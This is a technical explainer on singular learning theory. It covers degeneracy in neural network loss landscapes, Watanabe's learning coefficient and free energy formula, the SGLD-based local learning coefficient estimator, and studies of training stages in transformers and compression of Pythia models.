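# Degeneracy of neural network loss landscapes in singular learning theory

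## Why neural networks are singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings describe the same probability distribution. These models include neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s on, using algebraic geometry, because the standard theorems of statistics assume that such redundancy never occurs.

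A neural network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and a list w of d adjustable numbers, called parameters. We can treat it as a statistical model by having it predict a probability distribution p(y | x, w) over outputs y. In regression, this is usually a normal distribution with mean f(x, w) and variance 1. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution of examples. For the normal distribution above, both equal half the mean squared error plus a constant. Singular learning theory studies the geometry of the population loss, which can be computed exactly only in toy problems. The training loss is a noisy estimate of it.

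The simplest version of the theory assumes that some parameter setting w₀ reproduces the truth exactly. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is then ½E[(f(x, w) − f(x, w₀))²], where E is the average over inputs, and K(w) is zero exactly when w also reproduces the truth. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior density φ(w) and reweights each parameter by how well it predicted the data. The resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)). As n grows, the exponential penalizes excess loss more heavily, so the posterior concentrates around the minima of L. The behavior of Bayesian learning with a lot of data therefore depends on the shape of those minima.

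The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as each parameter changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of (∂ᵢ log p)(∂ⱼ log p) over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. For a Gaussian model with mean f and unit variance, this reduces to E[∂ᵢf · ∂ⱼf]. If the matrix is invertible, every small step in parameter space changes the predictions at first order. If it isn't, the derivative of f is zero in some direction for almost every input. At a perfect parameter, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of K, so the loss in such a direction stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically.

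A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere; otherwise, it is singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) takes this convention from Watanabe. The straight-line model f(x) = wx is regular because its Fisher matrix is the single number E[x²], which is positive unless every input is zero.

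### The smallest singular network

Splitting that one weight into two makes the model singular. The network f(x) = abx has one input, one linear hidden unit, and one output. Its derivative is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b. With unit Gaussian noise, the Fisher matrix is E[x²] times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is E[x²]² times (b²a² − ab·ab), which is zero for every a and b because both derivatives are multiples of the same function x. The flat direction is (a, −b), since raising a and lowering b by the same small percentage leaves their product unchanged to first order.

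Now let the true function be cx, so that K(a, b) = ½E[x²](ab − c)².

If c is not zero, the minima form the hyperbola ab = c, a smooth curve with two branches. Near any point on it, we can use u = ab − c and the position along the curve as coordinates. The loss is then ½E[x²]u², an ordinary parabola in u that does not depend on the position along the curve. One of the two parameters is therefore redundant, and the network could represent the same functions with a fixed at 1.

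If c is zero, the minima satisfy ab = 0, so they form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, each minimum still has one flat direction and one quadratic one. At the origin, either weight can move freely while the other stays at zero, but moving both raises the loss. Along the diagonal a = b = t, the loss is ½E[x²]t⁴, which is much flatter than a parabola near the origin. The Fisher matrix at the origin is zero in every entry. No smooth change of coordinates turns the crossing into a single line, so there is no redundant parameter to remove. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same loss, up to a constant factor, as his first example of a singularity.

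The two cases have the same architecture and differ only in the true slope, so the kind of degeneracy depends on the data as well as on the network.

### Where the degeneracy comes from

Larger networks have several sources of degeneracy.

| Source | What can change while the function stays the same | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of a ReLU unit | Multiply its incoming weights and bias by t > 0, divide its outgoing weights by t | Almost every parameter |
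| Redundant layers: two linear maps in a row, BA | Replace A by GA and B by BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G | Almost every parameter |
| Dead unit, with outgoing weights zero | Its incoming weights and bias, freely | Special parameters |
| Constant unit, with incoming weights zero | Its outgoing weights, against the biases of the next layer | Special parameters |
| Duplicate units, with equal incoming weights and biases | How they share the outgoing weight; only the sum counts | Special parameters |

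A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so doubling its input doubles its output, and halving the outgoing weights undoes the change. Murfet and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network a single nonzero weight or bias at a hidden unit is enough to make the Fisher matrix non-invertible. They also note that Watanabe's theorems require a loss with a convergent power series around every point, while a ReLU network's loss can lack even a third derivative. Strictly, the theorems cover smooth units such as tanh, and applying them to ReLU networks is an extrapolation.

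Degeneracy that is the same everywhere is fairly harmless. One could fix the scale of each ReLU unit, as with a = 1 above, and use fewer parameters. Filan raised this point in *31*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, with Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who brought the theory to deep learning. Murfet agreed that such symmetries are "boring". He thinks the important point is that the type of degeneracy varies across parameter space, because different regions hold different kinds of solution.

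The special parameters supply that variation. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) characterizes them for tanh networks with one hidden layer. These networks have no continuous rescaling symmetry, and Sussmann proved in 1992 that a parameter without dead, constant or duplicate units has only finitely many equivalents, all reached by swapping hidden units and flipping all the signs of individual units. (Two units also count as duplicates if their incoming weights and biases are exact negatives.) The exceptions have measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of hitting one. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes degenerate parameters in general as a measure-zero set, which is true for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks.

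Although these parameters have measure zero, they matter because learning does not pick parameters at random. If the true function needs fewer hidden units than the network has, then by Sussmann's theorem every parameter that represents it exactly contains a redundant unit. The posterior therefore concentrates on this measure-zero set. Real data rarely match a smaller network exactly, and it is harder to say how far this conclusion holds when the match is only approximate.

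In the 1999 conference paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe considers a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two tanh units without biases, a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), and the true function is zero. The perfect parameters satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0. These equations give six planes in the four-dimensional parameter space. On four of them, each unit outputs zero because its inner or outer weight is zero. On the other two, the units are duplicates whose outputs cancel. All six planes meet at the origin, in a more complicated version of the crossing in the abx network.

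Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, but it creates no flat direction, because the swapped setting is some distance from the original and the function generally changes between them. Each copy has the same surroundings as the original, so if one is a quadratic bowl, they all are. Counting sign flips, a tanh network with ten hidden units has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, copies of each non-redundant minimum. This multiplies the total posterior weight by the same factor and adds about 22 to its logarithm, regardless of the number of examples. Swaps make the model formally singular, since several parameter settings give the same distribution, but they don't make any minimum degenerate.

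When a network has a redundant unit, all the parameter settings that compute the same function form one connected set. In Farrugia-Roberts's construction, a dead unit first takes on the incoming weights of a working unit, which doesn't change the network's function because the dead unit's outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight then shifts gradually from the working unit to its copy, with the sum held constant, until the original unit is dead. Repeating these steps can rearrange the other units, so one dead unit is enough to connect the equivalent settings. When half or more of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments links any two of these settings.

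### What fails: the quadratic approximation and parameter counting

To compare models, a Bayesian computes the total weight Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw and prefers the model for which it is larger. The minus logarithm of Z is the free energy. In a regular model the Laplace approximation gives its value for large n:

1. Near the minimum ŵ of the training loss, replace Lₙ by a quadratic with Hessian H.
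2. The integral is now Gaussian and equals φ(ŵ) exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H).
3. Take minus the logarithm and keep the terms that grow with n. They are nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

The last expression is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between models. Its first term measures fit, and its second is a penalty for complexity. The posterior narrows to a width of about 1/√n in each of d directions, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the penalty.

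At a degenerate minimum, the determinant in step 2 tends to zero, and the formula divides by it. In the abx network with c not zero, the posterior narrows only across the hyperbola and keeps its full length along it. The correct penalty is ½ log n, but BIC uses log n. With a million examples, these are 6.9 and 13.8. Any error in BIC's coefficient of log n is an overestimate, because Watanabe proved that the true coefficient never exceeds d/2. Taken at face value, BIC would almost never recommend a deep network. Murfet and colleagues attribute this conclusion to "a serious mathematical error", which is applying a regular-model formula to a singular model.

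Counting only the directions in which the loss curves, by replacing d with the rank of the Fisher matrix, works when the loss is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory by Liam Carroll, explains why this fails in general. At the crossing in the abx network, the rank is zero, so the modified formula would treat the network as having no parameters there, although the loss rises in almost every direction. The formula must also account for growth slower than quadratic, which it does when Watanabe's learning coefficient replaces d/2.

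Murfet and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation on small ReLU networks. They froze the early layers and averaged predictions over an approximate posterior for the 18 weights in the last two. The degenerate Hessian made the Laplace version numerically unstable, while a version based on random sampling predicted better than the trained network alone in all four architectures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Laplace version also did far worse than the trained network when applied only to the last layer, where they expected the approximation to be sound. The slope of its test error against 1/n there was between about 1,100 and 2,200, compared with 1.4 to 10.7 for the trained network. Something besides singularity was evidently going wrong, so the case against the Laplace approximation rests on the algebra rather than on this experiment.

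### Origins of the theory

Researchers knew about the problems with counting parameters before anyone had a remedy. Watanabe's 1999 conference paper cites work from 1993 by Hagiwara, Toda and Usui on the problems of applying Akaike's information criterion, another parameter-counting rule, to layered networks. Watanabe's advance was to evaluate the integral Z at the singularities themselves. He used Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem, which shows how to separate any crossing into simpler pieces by a change of variables. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) announced the result, and *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001) was the journal version. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the general theory.

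For most of two decades, Watanabe, his students and his collaborators developed singular learning theory largely on their own. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, written at the University of Melbourne, presented it to deep learning researchers in 2020 and argued that large networks can predict well only because of their singularities. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and two colleagues founded the research organisation Timaeus around a research agenda that Daniel Murfet had drawn up. *Announcing Timaeus* gives its purpose as technical AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Murfet left the university in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He and Hoogland have since founded a larger non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

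## How the learning coefficient measures degeneracy

The learning coefficient measures degeneracy by volume. Take a small ball around a minimum w* in which no parameter has a lower population loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks, but at a degenerate minimum it shrinks slowly, because many moves barely raise the loss. Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to zero,

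V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d, and c is a positive constant.

Lau and colleagues interpret λ in terms of the number of bits needed to specify the near-optimal set within the ball, which is log₂ of the ratio of the ball's volume to V(ε). When m = 1, halving an already small ε adds λ bits. In a regular model λ is d/2, because halving the error narrows the set by a factor of √2 in each direction, which adds half a bit per parameter. In a degenerate model, halving the error adds fewer bits.

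### Two-parameter examples

The losses below all have a minimum of zero at the origin. The last column gives the area, within the square from −1 to 1, where the loss is under 0.0001.

| Loss | λ | m | Hessian rank at the origin | Minima | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 2 | one point | 0.0003 |
| 100(w₁² + w₂²) | 1 | 1 | 2 | one point | 0.000003 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | a line | 0.040 |
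| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | one point | 0.037 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | two crossing lines | 0.224 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | two crossing lines | 0.760 |

The near-optimal set for w₁² + w₂² is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε and λ = 1. The loss (w₁ + w₂)² depends only on the sum of the parameters, so its near-optimal set is a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. With a single parameter, w⁴ is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Coefficients add when the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, so w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

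The loss w₁²w₂² is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the abx network learning the zero function. It is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε. Where |w₁| is under √ε, w₂ can take any value in the square; elsewhere |w₂| must be under √ε/|w₁|. The total area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and the logarithm makes m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.04 × 5.6, or about 0.224, more than 700 times the area of the disc. Because of the logarithm, halving ε from 0.0001 takes only 0.41 extra bits, rather than the 0.5 that λ alone suggests.

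The last loss in the table also comes from a network. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a single hidden unit that raises its input to the power r, so f(x) = b(ax)^r. If the true function is zero, λ = 1/(2r), which gives the 1/4 in the table when r = 2. For any other function the network can represent, λ = 1/2.

### Why the coefficient is a rational number

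Watanabe's original definition uses a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where K is the excess loss and φ the prior density. The integral converges when z has a positive real part, and ζ extends to the rest of the complex plane except at isolated points, called poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is −λ, and m is its order. With a uniform prior on the square, K = w₁²w₂⁴ makes ζ(z) a multiple of 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), which has poles at −1/2 and −1/4. The larger pole gives λ = 1/4. For K = w₁²w₂², ζ(z) is a multiple of 1/(2z + 1)², and its double pole at −1/2 gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

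Each parameter in these integrals can be integrated separately because the loss is a product of powers. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities reduces every analytic loss to this case. It guarantees a change of variables, made of several patches, that turns the excess loss in each patch into a product of powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The factor by which the change of variables stretches volume also becomes a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), times a function that is never zero. Each variable produces a pole at −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and λ is the smallest of the fractions (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all patches. Since the exponents are whole numbers, λ is rational.

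For the disc, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the fraction. The factor u² gives k = 1, and the substitution scales area by |u|, which gives h = 1, so the fraction is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second patch with the two parameters exchanged covers the remaining directions and gives the same answer.

### Parameter counts, rank and curvature

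Half the rank of the Hessian equals λ only when the loss is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, as the crossing in the abx network illustrates. Other simple counts do not always equal λ either.

Counting flat directions is not a reliable way to measure degeneracy. The losses (w₁ + w₂)² and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ have the same λ, though the first has a line of minima and the second has only one minimum. The losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ have the same minima but different λ, because λ also depends on how fast the loss rises away from the minima.

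The Hessian has rank zero for the last three losses in the table, so its rank doesn't distinguish them, but the rank does limit λ. Each direction with curvature adds 1/2 to λ, and each direction without it adds at most 1/4. With rank r, λ therefore lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4. Graziani proves the upper limit for polynomial networks without dead or duplicate units, where d is the number of parameters left after removing rescaling symmetries. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that when every hidden unit raises its input to a high enough power, the rank drops exactly where some unit is dead or redundant. The required power is far higher than those used in practice. With two hidden layers and at most 10 units per layer, the proof needs a power above 72,900.

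Curvature affects c but not λ. Multiplying w₁² + w₂² by 100 shrinks the near-optimal area a hundredfold at every tolerance but leaves the exponent λ at 1. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) therefore advises against picturing λ as the breadth of a basin. Unlike λ, common measures of flatness, such as the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, distinguish the first two losses in the table and are zero for the last three. Another measure, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, is minus infinity at any degenerate minimum.

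Flatness measures also depend on how the network is parameterized. Rescaling a ReLU unit can make the same solution look much sharper. The learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that, near any point, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. This changes c but not the exponent or the multiplicity.

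The drawback of this invariance is that λ describes only the limit of small ε. The loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² is regular, with λ = 1. But within the square the second term never exceeds one millionth, so when ε is well above that, the area shrinks like √ε, as if λ were 1/2. A real network can have many directions that are nearly flat without being degenerate, and each adds 1/2 to λ, the same as a steeply curved direction.

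### Local and global coefficients

The coefficient at a particular minimum w* is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Watanabe's global coefficient uses the volume over the whole parameter space. It equals the smallest local coefficient among the global minima, because the term with the smallest exponent dominates the volume as ε goes to zero.

The local coefficient can vary along a connected set of minima. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, it is 1/2 at a typical point on the line w₁ = 0, where the loss grows quadratically away from the line, and 1/4 at a typical point on the line w₂ = 0, where the growth is quartic. The global coefficient is the smaller of these, 1/4. When the network abx learns the zero function, the local coefficient is 1/2 at every minimum. The origin, where the two lines of minima cross, differs from the other minima only in its multiplicity, which is 2 instead of 1.

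### The free energy formula

The volume law matters for learning because it determines how much posterior weight a region receives. With n examples, the factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The weight near w* is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of the region:

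Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to BIC. For the abx network learning zero from a million examples, λ log n is 6.9 and the multiplicity takes off 2.6.

This sketch ignores the noise in the training loss, and the actual proof needs several conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the parameter space must be bounded, the log likelihood must be analytic in the parameters, and the prior must be positive at w*. The point w* must also be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter in the region. Watanabe also requires "relatively finite variance", which means that all the best parameters in the region give the same distribution, and that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between this distribution and any other is at most a constant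 times its mean.

That last condition holds automatically if the region contains the truth. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. It also needs justification when we compare regions with different losses, since at most one of them can contain the truth.

Suppose one basin has λ = 5, and another has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01. The second basin has an advantage of 0.01n from its better fit and an extra penalty of 15 log n for its complexity. At n = 1,000 the advantage is 10 and the penalty is 104, so the simpler basin holds nearly all the posterior. At n = 100,000 the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is 173, so the more accurate basin holds nearly all of it. The two terms are equal at about n = 14,400. The simpler basin's share of the two basins' combined weight falls from about 99% at 500 examples before this crossover to about 1% at 500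 examples after it.

This calculation ignores the bounded terms. If they differ by 10 between the basins, the crossover moves by roughly 1,100 examples. They can differ by much more in a large network, because they include a contribution from every direction in parameter space.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested the prediction in a network for which λ can be derived exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, with only one input active at a time. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and certain regular polygons of these vectors are critical points of the loss. At the hexagon, all 18 parameters affect the loss, but rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the network ignores one input, so small changes to two weights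 and a bias also leave the loss unchanged, which lowers λ to 7. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon (0.069 versus 0.048), so the posterior should move from pentagons to hexagons as n grows. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found this transition.

### Exact values and bounds

Exact values of λ are rare because finding an explicit resolution of singularities is very hard. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that works for every polynomial loss in two parameters. It builds on a graphical method:

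1. Plot the exponents of each term as a point, so that w₁²w₂⁴ becomes (2, 4).
2. Shade everything above and to the right of the points, and fill in the shape until it is convex.
3. Follow the diagonal from the origin until it meets the shape at some point (δ, δ). Then λ = 1/δ.

For w₁²w₂⁴, the diagonal meets the shape at (4, 4), which gives the correct value, 1/4. For (w₁ + w₂)², it meets the shape at (1, 1), which wrongly gives 1 because the method only works in suitable coordinates. Using w₁ + w₂ as a single variable gives the correct value, 1/2. The algorithm finds such substitutions and comes with a proof of how many steps it needs.

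The same paper applies the algorithm to networks with squaring units whose layers all share one two-parameter weight matrix. At the zero function, λ falls from 3/4 at depth one to 3/124 at depth five, although the number of parameters stays at two. Each layer squares the previous layer's output, so at depth five the network's output depends on the parameters only through terms of degree 31 or higher, and small weights have almost no effect on it.

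The learning coefficient λ of a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units has an exact formula when the true function is zero. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it as λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2), where s is √H rounded down. With two hidden units, the case in which six planes of minima meet at the origin, λ is 2/3 and half the parameter count is 2. With 100 hidden units, λ is 5 and half the parameter count is 100.

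In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) bounds λ for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. When the true function is zero, λ is at most half of a count of pairs, each made up of an output and a product of inputs, such as x₁ or x₁x₂x₃. Pairs are counted from the lowest degree up, until their degrees sum to the number of weights into the hidden layer or the count reaches the number of weights out of it. If only part of the last pair's degree fits, the same fraction of the pair is counted. For tanh, only products of odd degree count. Kurumadani describes this as a shopping problem, with degrees as prices. For example, with two tanh units, one input and one output, the degrees can sum to at most 2. The count then includes x, which has degree 1, and a third of x³, which has degree 3. The total is 4/3, so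 λ is at most 2/3, which is its exact value.

Watanabe also derives an upper bound on λ for wide networks. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, his finite-width inequality puts λ at no more than 170,000, and Kurumadani's rule gives the same figure. If the input weights stay fixed at random values, λ is 500,000. Training them is therefore guaranteed to lower λ about threefold, even though it doubles the number of trainable parameters. Watanabe's own figure for this network is at most about 13,737, which would be a 36-fold reduction, but it comes from a formula for the limit of very many hidden units, and 10,000 is too few for the formula to apply. The zero function is also an extreme case, because it makes every hidden unit redundant.

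The most general exact result for deep networks is for linear ones, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. Miki Aoyagi derived λ for any depth, any layer widths and any rank of the true map. If the network has ℓ square matrices of side d, the true map is zero and ℓ divides d, her formula simplifies to λ = d²(ℓ + 1)/(4ℓ). With d = 100, λ is 5,000 for one matrix, 3,750 for two and 2,750 for ten, while half the parameter count rises from 5,000 to 50,000. Kurumadani's bound for two matrices is 5,000, so it isn't always tight. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the analysis to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. There is no such formula for transformers and other networks in practical use, so researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

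## Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Researchers estimate the coefficient λ in a trained network by randomly perturbing its weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues developed an estimator based on this idea, and later studies of language models used it.

### How the estimator works

If we knew the free energy of a small ball around the trained weights w*, we could subtract nLₙ(w*), divide by log n and get roughly λ. Computing that free energy means integrating over millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues approximate it:

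1. Replace the ball with a Gaussian pull toward w*. The sampler draws parameters with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where a larger γ keeps the draws closer to w*.
2. Set β, the inverse temperature, to 1/log n. This weakens the influence of the data, so the draws spread out more than in the ordinary posterior. Watanabe showed in 2013 that at this β the average of nLₙ(w) matches the leading terms of the free energy.
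3. Draw the parameters with SGLD. Each step moves the weights by η/2 times the sum of two forces, then adds Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight. One force is nβ times the downhill gradient of the loss on a small batch, and the other is γ(w* − w).
4. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest. The estimated LLC is nβ times the mean rise in loss above Lₙ(w*).

The volume law explains why step 4 recovers λ. When m = 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Weighting this volume by exp(−nβK) gives a gamma distribution for K with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ leaves λ. Without noise in the training loss, step 4 would recover λ for any large nβ. With noise, the draws at β = 1 stay so close to the minimum that random errors in Lₙ are about as large as the excess loss. At β = 1/log n, the draws reach higher losses,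 where the errors are smaller relative to the excess loss.

The Gaussian pull lowers the estimate. A quadratic direction with curvature μ should contribute ½ but instead contributes ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ). With nβ = 636 and γ = 100, this is 0.495 for a curvature of 16, 0.25 for 0.16, and 0.005 for 0.0016. The regular loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² would get an estimate of about 0.46, although its λ is 1. The estimated LLC is therefore a soft count of the directions that are steep at the sampler's scale. This may be more useful than λ for a network trained on finite data, but Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data.

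Multiplicity also slows the estimate's convergence to λ. For the loss w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, a million examples give an estimate of about 0.42 even without a Gaussian pull, while λ is 0.5. The estimate can also be negative, though λ never is, when w* is not a minimum and the sampler drifts to points with lower loss.

### The test against exact values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true λ. The estimates followed the exact values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They were accurate both at a known minimum of the population loss and at a minimum that SGD had found. The second case is closer to practice, where the same training data are used both to find the minimum and to measure how the loss rises around it.

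The test on deep linear networks shows that SGLD can work in a hundred million dimensions. It is less informative about other architectures, because these networks compute only linear functions and much of their degeneracy comes from exact symmetries. A language model may have many directions that are only nearly flat, and their effect on the estimate depends on the sampler's settings.

For other large networks there is no true value to calibrate against, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between networks that differ in only one factor, such as the learning rate of an image classifier. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows how arbitrary the absolute numbers can be. It reports running SGLD on individual components of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Averaging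 over the last 60 draws instead of all the steps typically raised the estimate by a factor of 1.89 but barely changed the ranking of the components. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.994.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC while they trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. The transformer had two layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers expected the LLC to level off between periods of change, by analogy with the Bayesian posterior, which can jump from one basin to another as data accumulate. They smoothed the LLC curve, found the plateaus where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero, and used them to divide training into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the network during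 each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the one before it, using bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token; the estimated LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and gets better at using earlier text |
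| LM5 | After 17,000 | None |

The heads that form in LM3 and LM4 make up an induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. For example, if "Marie Curie" has already appeared, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". The circuit's development crosses the stage boundaries. Its heads began to work together in LM2, before they had a measurable effect on the output, and attention to the previous token increased through both LM3 and LM4.

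A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear function from examples in its input. In the first stage of training it ignored the examples and predicted zero, and in the second it learned to use them. During the third and fourth stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, the estimated LLC fell sharply while the network got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

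Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of the falls in LLC an open problem. In the usual Bayesian transition, the posterior shifts to a region of lower loss but higher λ, and theories of deep linear networks also predict growing complexity. A fall is still consistent with singular learning theory, because a lower λ at the same loss would reduce the free energy. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalization layer shrank to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. They conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall. For LM3, they suggest only that interaction between heads may be involved.

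The word "drives" in the paper's title implies that degeneracy causes development, but the evidence is that the two change at about the same time. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. In the method's favor, it divided training into stages without prior knowledge of which circuits to look for, and runs from other random starting points gave similar divisions. In the regression network, statistics of the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries. However, many things change during training, so a search within any given stage is likely to find some matching change, although the search found no match for two of the ten stages.

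### Compression of the Pythia models

If λ measures how much information it takes to specify a solution, networks with a lower λ should be easier to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for an idealized code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A sender first transmits an approximate distribution from an agreed list, then uses it to encode and send the n examples. Distributions that occupy more of the parameter space get shorter codewords, so degenerate solutions take fewer bits to transmit. With a finer list, the chosen distribution fits the data better but its codeword is longer. The best tolerance for approximation error is of order 1/n, because n examples can't support finer distinctions. By the volume law, the message then exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. The proof assumes independent examples and a model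 that contains the true distribution.

Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints that the developers had saved during training and released. They measured how far they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by a set amount. They mainly used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Models with higher estimated LLCs tended to be less compressible. For quantization, the relation between the estimated LLC and compressibility in bits was linear over a large part of training.

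Urdshals and colleagues treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates for large models, where the true values are unknown, but it is only partly independent. Quantization rounds the weights and SGLD adds noise to them, so a network whose loss is robust to one is likely to be robust to the other, even if the estimate is far from λ. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its code is not a rounding scheme and its result holds only as n grows.

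### Comparison with a known circuit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by working out what its parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field whose coauthors include Hoogland and Murfet, suggests that theories of why networks generalize could show how to divide a network into meaningful parts. But it lists singular learning theory among those that so far either offer no mathematics that interpretability researchers can readily apply or lack a working link to their methods. One of its open questions is whether interpretability can be connected to theories like this one. The survey also cites Hoogland and colleagues' stages as an example of a developmental view that might lead to better divisions, and a related study as evidence that networks may acquire capabilities in stages.

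Ji and colleagues tried to make the connection by studying how Pythia-1B predicts the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary hidden units), or 144 components in all. By removing components or altering their outputs, they identified 26 that form a circuit for the task. As a check, they deleted the directions in which the circuit appeared to store the list of open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

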